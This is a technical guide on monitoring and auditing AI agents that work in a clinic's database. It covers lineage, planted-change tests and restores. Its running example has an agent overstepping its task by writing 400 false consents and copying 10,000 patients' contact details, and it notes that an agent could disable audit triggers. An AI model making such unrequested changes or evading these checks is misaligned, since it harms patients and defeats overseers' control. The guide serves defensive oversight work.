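In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic health information held by most health providers and insurers. Its audit standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" holding such data (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). A separate integrity standard requires policies and procedures to protect the data from improper alteration or destruction. The rule also calls for an electronic way to confirm that nobody has altered the data without authority, which is close to what the state diff does. This measure is "addressable", so a clinic may use an alternative if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable. Each user must have a unique name or number, and the clinic must regularly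 review its activity records.

The audit standard doesn't mention old and new values, so a clinic could arguably satisfy it with a log of statements. But the clinic would struggle to use that log to show that it had protected 400 consents from improper alteration.

In January 2025, the US health department proposed stricter rules that would remove most of the "addressable" exceptions. The rules are not yet law, and the department has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains enforceable in the meantime.

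HIPAA's breach notification rule covers the unpermitted acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information. It doesn't list alteration, so the 400 false consents alone may not require notice. Researchers' use of those patients' records might, and so might somebody reading the reminder table. If there was a breach, the clinic must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it.

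The US rule on electronic records in drug and device work, 21 CFR Part 11, is more specific about changes. It applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration's other rules require, which can include consents for a drug trial. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the trail must be kept at least as long as the record. The clinic's trigger would preserve the earlier values as required, but a log containing only the update statement would not. In guidance from 2003, the agency says it will use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail clause, but the rules that require the underlying records still apply.

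The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The European authorities' guidance treats accidental alteration as a breach of integrity, so a clinic would be taking a risk by arguing that an agent using its own permissions did not breach security.

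Under Article 33, the clinic must notify its supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Where possible, it must give the approximate number of people and records affected, both of which it would get from the audit entries. The clinic must also tell the patients if the risk is high, which it could be if researchers have already used the records. It must document every breach, including those it doesn't report.

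In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. A regulation from the same package became law in July 2026, but it amends the EU AI Act and two other laws, not the GDPR. Owners should check the current text of the GDPR and Part 11 before writing a deadline or retention period into their procedures.

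The AI Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao reports that the requirement will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the Act doesn't require cryptographic protection for the log. An ordinary editable file could therefore satisfy that part of the law, even though an investigator would have little reason to trust it.

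## Tracing where protected data has been copied

The audit entries connect the reminder table to session 118, but another program may have already copied the 10,000 phone numbers from that table into a queue for text messages. To clean up, or to delete one patient's number when she asks, the clinic has to find every copy, including copies of copies. To do this, it needs data lineage, the record of which data came from which.

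### The lineage graph

People usually draw lineage as a graph. The nodes are tables or columns, and an arrow runs from each source to whatever was derived from it.

The clinic's table-level graph gains one arrow, from the patients table to the reminders table. It would gain the same arrow if the agent had copied only preferred languages, so the practice manager couldn't tell from it whether protected data had been copied. A column-level graph shows that the agent copied names and phone numbers.

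Zhang, Miao and Wang (2025), in *LINEAGEX*, count an input column as a source if changing it could change the output. This includes columns that a query uses only to choose rows. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet*, part of an open standard for recording lineage, marks an arrow as direct if the output value comes from the input value, and as indirect if the input only affects the result, for example as a filter. Suppose the clinic builds a list for researchers every night:

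```sql
CREATE TABLE research_list AS
  SELECT p.name FROM patients p JOIN consents c ON c.patient_id = p.id
  WHERE c.research_consent = 'agreed';
```

A direct arrow runs from the patients' names to the list, and an indirect one runs from the consent field. The list contains no consent values, so an investigator has to follow the indirect arrows to find which reports used the 400 false consents.

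Row-level lineage is finer still. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of the database literature, describes the lineage of an output row as the set of input rows that contributed to it. Where-provenance identifies the exact cell that a value came from. A database can record this information while a query runs, which takes extra time and storage, or reconstruct it later if the source data still exists. A simpler substitute is to require every copy to include the patient's identifier. The agent's reminder table has no such identifier, so the clinic would have to search it by name or number.

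Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. If an agent matches the clinic's patients against a public phone directory, it can take each number from either table and get the same result. Both queries produce a list of the clinic's patients, but the direct arrow starts at the protected column in one and at the directory in the other. The indirect arrow from the matching condition appears in both.

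### Reading the SQL or recording the run

A program can extract lineage from the text of logged statements without running them. The main difficulty is that the text may be incomplete. In an example from Zhang, Miao and Wang, an existing tool left out four real columns because the query used `SELECT *`, which means "all columns", instead of naming them. If the clinic's agent had used `SELECT *`, its statement would not have mentioned names or phone numbers. The program therefore needs the table definitions from when the statement ran, which the clinic has from its frozen-schema test.

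This method can be accurate when the definitions are available. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a test of SQLGlot, a widely used SQL parser, on 13 projects. The researchers changed the values in one source column, reran the real query and noted which output columns changed. SQLGlot's column lineage contained 904 correct arrows and no false ones, but missed 54. It also omitted 225 cases in which a column used for joining or grouping changed a total, because the method covers only direct arrows.

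Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, list three blind spots of the same parser: views whose definitions it doesn't have, stored procedures, and columns that a query renames several times. They argue that their program errs on the safe side in all three, because it treats a result as fully sensitive whenever extraction fails. This is doubtful for views, because the parser can read a query on a view without error and record the view as the source, which wouldn't trigger that rule.

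Alternatively, the database engine can report lineage as it runs each query. OpenLineage can take the links between source and destination columns from the engine's execution plan. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) describes this kind of record for Presto, a query engine for large data stores. Presto sends one event when it creates a query and another when the query succeeds or fails, and it supplies the lineage at the end. A program that reads the clinic's statement log has to check separately whether a copy succeeded or was rolled back.

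A run-time record can contain false arrows. *Toward More Precise Lineage* (Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues) explains that OpenLineage by default assumes that everything a job reads feeds everything it writes. A job that copies table A to C and table B to D is therefore recorded with four arrows, two of them false. The paper proposes letting the program state each arrow itself, and OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet* now documents a format for this that also covers views. If the clinic recorded a whole agent session as one job, and the agent read the patients table and changed a setting, the graph would show patient data flowing into the settings. PostgreSQL doesn't send lineage events itself, so the clinic would parse the database's statement log and treat each statement as a separate job.

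### Comparing the graph before and after

With a graph from before the session and another from after it, the check has five steps:

1. Label the protected columns in the inventory. The clinic labels patients' names and phone numbers "contact details", and the practice manager lists the places approved to hold them.
2. Build the earlier graph from the views in the schema and the statements already logged. Add the session's statements to get the later one.
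3. Pass each label along the arrows until no node gains another label.
4. List the arrows that are only in the later graph.
5. Flag each new arrow that carries a label to a place not approved for it.

For a node v with arrows from u₁ to uₖ, the third step is

labels(v) = own(v) ∪ labels(u₁) ∪ … ∪ labels(uₖ)

where own(v) holds the labels that a person gave to v, and ∪ combines sets. For the clinic's session, the program prints:

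```text
contact details: approved for patients, appointment_list

NEW  patients.name   -> reminders.name    contact details
NEW  patients.phone  -> reminders.phone   contact details
FAIL: 2 new arrows lead to a place not approved for this label
```

The frozen-schema test had already found the new table. The lineage check also shows that the table holds contact details and where they came from. This check would work just as well if the agent had copied the details into an existing table.

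Passing labels along matters when data is copied more than once. A later statement might copy numbers from the reminder table into the message queue without referencing the patients table. The queue still gets the label, because the reminder table already has it. The graph also has to keep tables that no longer exist. Otherwise, an agent that copied the numbers onwards and then dropped the reminder table would erase the connection between the patients table and the queue.

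More data can also flow along an existing arrow. On the night after the session, the research list includes 400 more patients because their consents now read "agreed". The comparison passes because it checks only for new arrows.

### When the data passes through the agent

The largest gap is that the agent can carry the data itself. It reads the rows, the harness returns them as text, and the agent writes them back as plain values:

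```sql
SELECT name, phone FROM patients;

INSERT INTO reminders (name, phone)
  VALUES ('Ana Ruiz', '555-010-4477'), ...;
```

No statement links the two tables. For 10,000 patients, the agent would more likely copy the data with a short script, which leaves the same gap. Cheney and colleagues say that a row a query builds from constants has "empty" lineage. When an agent's write has empty lineage, the clinic should treat the data's origin as unknown, and flag the write if the new column looks like a protected one.

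If the clinic has the script, it can change every phone number in a scratch copy of the database, run the script there and see which columns change. This method, borrowed from *DataTrace*, works less well when the model did the copying, because the model may take different steps on a second run.

### Matching values

The most direct way to find copies is to search for protected values in the columns that the agent created or wrote to. A program first converts the values to a common format, for example by stripping everything but the digits from phone numbers. It then hashes each value and counts how many of the hashes also appear in a stored set of hashes from the protected column.

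| Column the agent wrote to | Values | Also in `patients.phone` |
|---|---|---|
| `reminders.phone` | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| `suppliers.phone` | 60 | 2 |

All 10,000 numbers in the reminder table match, which leaves no reasonable doubt that they are the patients' numbers. The two suppliers whose numbers match may also be patients. The program should report the number of matches as well as the percentage, because 10,000 copied numbers in a column of 100,000 would be only a 10% match.

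Hashing lets the checking program work without a readable copy of the numbers. But as with the consents in the audit log, somebody could recover the numbers by hashing every possible value. The program should therefore use a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and keep the key away from the agent.

This method suits values that are nearly unique. It doesn't help with the consent field, where "agreed" occurs thousands of times and could match a column in any table. For such fields the program can match combinations, such as a name and a date of birth. The program will miss numbers that an agent has shortened, encrypted or put in the middle of a note, unless it looks for each of these forms. A match also doesn't show which column was copied from the other, so the clinic has to check which one held the values first.

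### Searching for marked rows

A fictional patient with a number that exists nowhere else takes less work to search for. The clinic searches for that number in every table, file and log it can read, and any match outside the patients table and the approved places indicates a copy. A copy of the whole table will include the fictional patient, but a copy of selected patients may not, for the reasons given earlier about which rows an agent chooses.

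Marked rows can also help detect copies in places the clinic can't search. If a fictional patient's number belongs to a phone the clinic owns, a text message from an unknown sender suggests that somebody outside has the list. However, staff have to keep the fictional patients out of statistics, invoices and real appointments without making them recognisable to an agent.

### Recording what the agent read

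Matching and marking both look for the copy after it exists. A record of what the agent read shows where a copy could have come from. The setting `log_statement = 'mod'` from the audit is not enough, because it leaves out ordinary reads, and also `COPY ... TO`, which writes a table to a file. The clinic can log everything for the agent's account alone:

```sql
ALTER ROLE agent_s118 SET log_statement = 'all';
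```

This records the queries but not the rows they returned. The harness has those results, and a useful record would link them to the queries. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, lists what a record of a tool call must include: the tool, its definition, the arguments, the result, and whatever used the result later. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) implements part of this by extending PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. It records tool calls, including those that use the Model Context Protocol, and links each to the model calls that informed it. An auditor would still have to compare values to learn where each phone number was copied.

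The record has to be separate from the model's context. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which proposes a database of agents' work, points out that long-running agents often replace earlier messages with summaries. By the time the clinic investigates, the agent may have replaced the 10,000 rows with the sentence "read the patient list". A log that keeps the rows is another copy of protected data, so it is better to store patients' identifiers or keyed hashes.

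Once the clinic knows what the agent read, it needs a rule for labelling what the agent wrote. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the simplest rule, which gives the model's output the labels of everything in its input. This rule misses nothing as long as the labels are complete, but it labels too much. If the clinic's agent looks at one patient's row to check a format, everything it writes for the rest of the session is labelled as contact details. The paper also mentions a more selective approach, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone.

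*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies a similar idea before data leaves. The owner registers each sensitive record with the people who may receive it. A program then pauses every outgoing write and checks it against the records the agent may have drawn on. Because the program doesn't rely on the outgoing text alone, it can also account for data that the agent has paraphrased.

Other methods try to determine afterwards whether data from a particular source reached a particular output. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reads an agent's complete log after the session. In one test case, an agent rewrites a confidential note about a patient's cancer treatment in polished language and adds it to a research memo. NeuroTaint compares the meaning of the two texts. If it finds no similarity, it assesses whether the write would still have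 happened without the source. It also follows data that an agent stores in one session and uses days later. NeuroTaint found most of the flows in 400 scenarios and raised few false alarms, but the researchers had written the scenarios themselves, and the method needs the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

A smaller test shows how hard it is to trace copied data in free text. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng et al., 2026) matched each sentence of an agent's answer to the input that supported it. The test covered 71 Chinese sentences. In nearly every case, the wording was too different from the source to meet the usual thresholds for plagiarism or duplicates, because the model had rephrased it. The paper's own method, which compares meaning, identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on the model that wrote them. That is accurate enough to suggest where to look,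 but not to prove that a patient's data was copied. Phone numbers are easier to trace, because an agent has to keep the digits intact for reminders to work.

### Making each value carry its source

Instead of reconstructing lineage later, a system can require it to be recorded when data is written. Researchers were working on this long before agents, because people also copy data by hand. In *Provenance Management*, Buneman, Chapman and Cheney recorded users' actions as they copied data between databases. The recording added a fairly high load at first, but simple optimisations reduced it to an acceptable level.

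*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a materials laboratory where agents made 2,043 of 7,710 database writes in seven months. In six studies recorded by people, staff had typed in 26 values without linking them to a file. Only 13 of these matched what the laboratory's software extracted from the attached files; four differed, and the software couldn't extract the other nine. In two studies recorded by agents, the agents named a source file for every reported number, but only in free text, and stored none of their results in the table meant for values.

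Penkov and Shen then changed the write tool so that an agent can send a source with each value: the file, the program that read it, that program's version and the name of the quantity. A value without a source is labeled "Unknown". For a calculated value, the server applies a registered formula to stored inputs instead of accepting the agent's figure. A separate check can extract every value again and report any that have changed.

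In two new studies, agents stored 46 values this way, and the check reproduced all of them. Results from an independent script closely matched 44 of the values and differed by up to about 10% on the other two, which depend on how one divides the raw data. The agents had instructions to store only extracted or calculated values, so the test shows that the mechanism works when an agent uses it, but not how often an agent would leave the source out.

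The clinic could also keep the agent from handling phone numbers at all. A reminder table needs only the patient's identifier and the appointment time. The program that sends the messages can look up the number in the patients table, so there is no second copy to trace, and a patient who has her number deleted stops getting reminders.

### Copies outside the database

Lineage from SQL can't follow data after it leaves the database. If the agent saves the patient list as a file, the log may show the read, and the harness may show a command that wrote a file, but somebody has to match the two by time and content. If the model runs on another company's servers, every row the agent reads has already left the clinic, even if the agent writes nothing. Before the session, the practice manager has to either list the model's provider as an approved place for the data or keep contact details out of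 the agent's reach.

Logs can also hold copies of protected data, and they are easy to forget. An `INSERT` with plain values puts the names and numbers into the statement log, and the agent's saved transcript may hold them too. The clinic's own checks also copy data into table snapshots and audit entries, which belong in the graph as approved places with an expiry date.

Backups copy everything, including mistakes. If the clinic drops the reminder table on Tuesday, Monday night's backup still contains it, and restoring that backup brings back the table and everyone's access to it. Editing old backups is impractical, so the clinic should keep a list of deletions and repeat them after any restoration.

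Agents can also store results for later use, sometimes in a memory that several agents share. Sangaraju and Vissa give the example of a finance department's agent that uses income data to select 12,400 high-value customers. The stored result holds only customer numbers, so a marketing agent with no right to see incomes can retrieve it and learn who earns a lot. Their program records which columns were used to produce each result, and releases the result only to a requester who may see all the sensitive ones.

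In simulations without the lineage check, 18.8% and 25.5% of retrievals leaked restricted data, depending on the database schema. With complete lineage, none did, which follows from the design. With only half of the columns recorded, 16.3% and 10.3% of retrievals still leaked, and the leaks stopped only when the record was 75% complete for one schema and 90% for the other. The check also made agents repeat work, because the share of requests they could answer from memory fell from about 96% to 82%. A trial with real SQL and an agent had no leaks, but it included only nine exchanges.

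### Totals and other derived data

Passing labels along every arrow eventually labels almost everything. The number of patients the clinic has is derived from the patients table, but nobody needs protecting from it. Software can show that a total came from protected columns. Whether the total needs the same protection is a decision for the owner, who should write it down as a rule. The clinic's owners might agree on these:

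| What the agent makes | Does the label carry over? |
|---|---|
| Phone numbers in a different format | Yes |
| Hashed phone numbers | Yes, because somebody could try every number |
| Identifiers of patients with a penicillin allergy | Yes, because being on the list reveals the allergy |
| Number of patients for each preferred language | No, if every group has at least ten patients |
| A risk score calculated from several medical fields | Yes, until the medical director decides otherwise |

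The type of arrow helps to apply such rules but can't replace them. OpenLineage has a flag for arrows that obscure the original value, and gives hashing and counting as examples. A program that removed the label whenever the flag was set would remove it from the hashed phone numbers as well as the harmless counts. Presto currently sets the flag to "false" for every arrow, so a rule based on it would never remove the label.

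The risk score needs its own rule because its sources can't be identified from its name. Sangaraju and Vissa consider such features the most serious gap in their method. If nobody recorded that a score came from income, their program will release it to people who aren't allowed to see incomes.

Comparing totals can also reveal one patient's data, even when no single total does. Suppose one report says that 20 patients take a combined 100 mg of a drug each day, and a second report, which leaves out one of them, gives 92 mg for the other 19. Anyone who has both reports can work out that the omitted patient takes 8 mg a day. A minimum group size of ten would allow both reports. The medical director would have to limit which overlapping totals an agent may produce, or have a program add small random errors to the totals.

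## Measuring whether the checks work

The clinic now has a schema test, a record comparison, a write audit and a lineage check, but it doesn't know whether any of them would detect an unauthorised change by an agent. A month without alarms could mean that every agent made only permitted changes, or that the audit trigger has been off since the last upgrade. The clinic can test the checks by making unauthorised changes to a copy of the database and seeing which ones they detect.

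### Planting known changes

Programmers use a similar method, called mutation testing, to check their tests. They put small deliberate errors into a program and count how many the tests find. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, concluded that developers who use the method write more tests and that their tests miss fewer planted errors. *FlyCatcher* (2026), which used planted errors to evaluate its checks on running software, cites evidence that finding planted errors correlates strongly with finding real ones. This evidence comes from program code, so it may not hold as well for databases.

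As mentioned earlier, Kaya and colleagues used planted damage to test their state comparison before their main experiment. The clinic can test all its checks in the same way:

1. Restore a recent backup to a separate server, with its accounts and access rules, and disconnect it from the text-message service and anything else outside.
2. Install the checks with the same settings and schedules as in production.
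3. Ask somebody who didn't write the checks to prepare at least one change of each type described earlier, in a small and a large version.
4. Make one change at a time under an agent's login, wait for the checks to run and then reset the copy. In between, run ordinary approved tasks to see whether they cause alarms.
5. Record which check raised an alarm, whether it named the right rows or objects, and when the owner of the data knew about the change.

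Planting several changes at once would make the checks look more effective than they are. In the clinic's original session, the schema test detected the mandatory consent field, which led the investigator to the 400 false consents. If the clinic had planted both changes together, it might have credited the schema test with finding the false consents, which that test can't do alone.

Resetting the copy can be the slowest step. *Planarian* (2026) describes Dolt, a database that lets users branch, revert and merge data much as programmers do with code. In PostgreSQL, the clinic can create a fresh copy for each test from a template database, but it must reset the accounts separately.

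Part of the record might look like this (the results are invented):

| Planted change | What raised the alarm | Time until the owner knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 empty allergy fields set to "none" | Record comparison and write audit | 6 minutes |
| One patient marked as deleted | Record comparison and write audit | 6 minutes |
| A row-level security rule rewritten under its old name | Schema test | 6 minutes |
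| The patient list saved to a file | Search for the fictional patient's number | 15 hours |
| Ten phone numbers pasted into the agent's final report | Nothing | Never |

The clock stops when the owner knows, because an alarm that goes to an unread mailbox leaves the change as silent as before.

### How much a good score proves

Suppose the clinic plants 20 changes and the checks catch all of them. Checks that miss 14% of changes would still do this about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a miss rate of 5% with the same confidence, the clinic would need to plant about 60 changes, and the checks would have to catch them all.

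The planted changes also have to differ from one another. Most of these checks give the same result every time they run on the same change, so planting one change 60 times is little better than planting it once. Even 60 different changes aren't a random sample of what agents do, because a person chose them.

The clinic should count every planted change that its checks don't catch as a miss, unless it can show that the change altered nothing. *DatalogBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that write programs in the query language Datalog, planted errors in its 136 reference programs to see whether its tests would catch them. Of the 1,521 altered programs that compiled, the tests caught 1,440, or 94.7%. Some of the other 81 may have behaved exactly like the originals, but the benchmark counts every unresolved case as a miss.

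Kaya and colleagues passed the test, but their scoring still had gaps. They had planted an administrator's password and set up a flag to record whenever an agent used it. On Cassandra, the flag compared the agent's login with a list that didn't exist for that system, so it could never be triggered and missed four uses. The researchers found this only when they recounted the raw records. Using the password once on each system before the experiment would have exposed the fault. The clinic should therefore test every alarm on each database that alarm covers, and repeat the tests whenever it upgrades the database or a migration tool.

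### Why most alarms can be false

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, and 50 of them contain an unauthorised change. A check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the clean sessions:

0.90 × 50 = 45 real alarms

0.02 × 9,950 = 199 false alarms

The staff receive 244 alarms, about eight a day, and only 45 of them (18%) are real. Clean sessions outnumber the others by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on clean sessions produces most of the alarms.

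In general, if p is the share of sessions with an unauthorised change, d the share of these that the check catches, and f the share of clean sessions it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A perfect catch rate would raise the share of alarms that are real from 18% to only 20%, while cutting the false flag rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%. For a check like this one, preventing flags on harmless differences is a better use of time than trying to catch the last few misses, at least until staff can investigate every alarm.

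In 9,468 trials, Kaya and colleagues' scoring program flagged six as cases where an agent had left behind a setting that would destroy data later. When the researchers read the six, they found only one was genuine. A check can also cause its own false alarm. In one trial on Valkey, the comparison showed every object missing, although no statement the agent sent could have done that. The researchers think their program restarted the server, which then loaded an empty data set.

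In the company's example, the check also misses five changes among the 9,756 sessions that raised no alarm. If staff examined 60 of those sessions by hand each month, they would have about a 3% chance of finding any of them. The company can therefore use real sessions to measure how often a check raises false alarms, but they provide very little information about how often it misses changes, so the company needs planted changes.

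### What a second check adds

Suppose the company adds a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks make errors independently. The table gives monthly averages, so some counts aren't whole numbers.

| When staff get an alarm | Unauthorised changes caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Either of two checks flags the session | 49.5 | 394 | 11% |
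| Both checks flag the session | 40.5 | 4 | 91% |

The company can combine the last two rows by investigating at once when both checks flag a session, which happens about 44 times a month, and leaving the other 399 flagged sessions for the next day. On average, nine of those 399 contain a real change.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If both checks miss the same five changes, the company still catches only 45 and may get up to twice as many false alarms. Checks often fail together because they rely on the same material. A row count and a digest of the same table will both miss data being copied out of the database. If the inventory omits a table, every check built on the inventory may skip that table. An agent with a superuser account can switch off the audit trigger and the event trigger in the same session. False alarms have shared causes too, such as a receptionist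 registering a patient while the agent is working.

Two checks that rely on the same source can miss the same failures. After the trials, Kaya and colleagues made a broad count and found lost production data or unrequested changes to it in 698 of the 7,344 trials. The marked rows revealed 612 of these. A second check that looked only at marked rows would also have missed the other 86, but a row count would have caught those in which agents had deleted unmarked rows.

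Checks complement each other better when they work differently. Meta runs two tests for hardware that silently corrupts data. According to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, one of them, Fleetscanner, covered 93% of a family of defects over three years, including 23% that the other test, Ripple, could not reach. Ripple alone found another 7%. Ripple also reaches 70% coverage in 15 days, which would take Fleetscanner six months, so running both finds defects sooner. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that they leave out any defects that both tests missed. With planted changes, the clinic can count the ones that every check missed because it knows how many there are.

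The clinic can use its own results to see whether two checks tend to miss the same changes. If each check misses 10 of the same 100 planted changes and their errors are independent, about one change should get past both. If eight get past both, the second check adds little, and the clinic should look for what the checks have in common.

### The time left to undo a change

The clinic's results also record how long each alarm took. Whether that was fast enough depends on how long the clinic can still undo the change. In the worst case, an agent makes a change just after a check has run, so

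interval between checks + running time + time to respond < time left to undo

The analytics database ClickHouse, for example, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. An owner can restore it with one command in that time, unless the agent dropped it with an option that deletes it immediately. If a check runs every five minutes and takes 20 seconds, and a response follows within two minutes, at most 440 seconds pass between the drop and the response, which is just soon enough. A check that runs every ten minutes could be too late, and a nightly check nearly always would be.

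Other deadlines depend on when the change would do harm. If an agent shortens the retention period for the clinic's access log, the clinic has until the nightly clean-up job runs to restore it without losing entries. The clinic may have to remove a false consent before the next research list is due. If somebody has already read the phone numbers in the reminder table, reversing the change won't undo the disclosure.

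### What Kaya and colleagues could restore

Kaya and colleagues replayed the agents' actions on ClickHouse and Cassandra and tried to recover the data within seconds, to find out which losses were permanent. They added this test to the experiment late. It gives both systems their best chance of recovery, because an owner who noticed the loss later might miss ClickHouse's recovery window.

Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. In the main trials, agents destroyed marked records on Cassandra 83 times, and the snapshots reversed the damage in all but one case, where the agent had used an ordinary update, which doesn't trigger a snapshot. If the clinic used Cassandra, these snapshots wouldn't help with the 400 false consents.

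On ClickHouse, 33 of 83 comparable losses remained after the recovery attempt. The researchers recovered dropped and detached tables, but ClickHouse has no similar way to undo emptying a table, deleting rows or changing values.

PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite could not reverse a committed mistake without preparation. For these four, the researchers ran scripted mistakes with and without the minimum backup that each vendor's instructions describe:

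| Database | Mistakes that permanently destroyed protected rows, without a backup | With the minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

Waiting ten minutes before restoring made no difference. The researchers didn't test longer delays because nothing in these four set-ups expires. They treat the full recovery as evidence that the vendors' instructions work, not as an estimate of how often a real recovery would succeed.

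On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup did not remove the superuser account that one mistake had created, because the backup covered only the application's databases and was restored onto the same server. PostgreSQL's backup covered the whole server, so restoring it removed the account. A MySQL backup that includes the account tables might do the same, but the study didn't test one. All the protected rows came back even where the account remained, so a clinic that checked only its patient records would have declared the recovery complete and left an intruder's account in place.

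### How long to keep backups

With an ordinary backup, the deadline is the day the clinic deletes the last good copy. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's guide to running large services, describes a study of 19 data recoveries at the company. The hardest cases involved minor corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks or months after a software bug began causing it. Slides from a 2021 USENIX conference give a similar range of delays for corruption caused by, for example, a bad migration or schema update.

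If the clinic keeps nightly backups for 14 days and discovers the false consents on day 20, every remaining backup contains them. A live replica doesn't help either, because it copies a wrong value almost immediately. Keeping the old values from the write audit, or the copies of protected tables made before each session, is cheaper than keeping every backup for a year, as long as both are out of the agent's reach.

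Even an old backup may contain bad data. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be consistent and still contain a document that failed validation. The clinic should run its checks on the restored copy before using any of it.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested whether backups of an agent's stored state survive attacks carried out through the agent. Ordinary backups reversed simple corruption. When the attack also destroyed the backups the agent could reach, only those in protected storage survived. In a further test, the protected backups restored the original state after all eight attacks.

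### Keeping the work done since

In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, nobody used the made-up shop after the researchers had filled it with data, so a full restoration had no later work to erase. In a real clinic, receptionists may register 60 patients between the agent's session on Monday and the alarm on Wednesday. Restoring the database to Monday afternoon would correct the consents but delete those 60 registrations.

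In the self-state study, the researchers added one legitimate update in each of their main tests, and every successful restoration removed it. A system would lose more updates if it were busier or took longer to notice the attack. Google warns that merging old data with current data makes a restoration much more complicated.

The clinic can instead restore the backup to a separate place and bring back only the values the agent changed. With a copy of the old consents in a schema called `restored`, the repair might be:

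```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE consents ALTER COLUMN research_consent DROP NOT NULL;

UPDATE consents c SET research_consent = NULL
  FROM restored.consents r
  WHERE r.id = c.id
    AND r.research_consent IS NULL
    AND c.research_consent = 'agreed'
    AND c.signed_on IS NULL;
COMMIT;
```

The last condition keeps the repair from erasing the genuine agreements of patients who have signed a consent form since Monday. If a receptionist asked a patient in person, saw that the patient was already marked "agreed" and saved nothing, the database has no record of the patient's answer, and somebody will have to ask again.

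This repair is a bulk change to protected data, so it needs its own entry on an approved-change list and the same comparison before the commit. The clinic should rehearse it on the test copy, with a few legitimate entries added after the planted change, and confirm that the repair preserves them. Google has its teams practise restoring data, rather than practise making backups, because a backup is useful only if somebody can load it.

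### An acceptance list

A reviewer can judge the clinic's set-up by asking for eight results. A written policy or a vendor's description doesn't replace any of them.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Result to ask for |
|---|---|
| Do the checks find unauthorised changes? | Planted-change results for every type of change, dated after the last upgrade, with unexplained misses counted |
| Does the owner hear in time? | The time until the owner knew of each planted change, next to the time left to undo it |
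| Can staff keep up with the alarms? | Last month's alarms, divided into real, false and not yet investigated |
| Can the agent tamper with the checks? | Refused attempts, made under the agent's login, to edit the approved-change list, the schema baseline, the audit log and the old copies |
| Is the write audit complete? | A protected table rebuilt from an old copy and the logged changes, identical to the live one |
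| Can staff restore the database? | A recent restoration on a separate server, including a comparison of its accounts with the approved list |
| Can staff repair one change without losing later work? | A planted change reversed on a copy, with the legitimate entries made after it still there |
| Who has accepted the remaining gaps? | A list of planted changes that no check found, each with the name of the data owner who accepted the risk |
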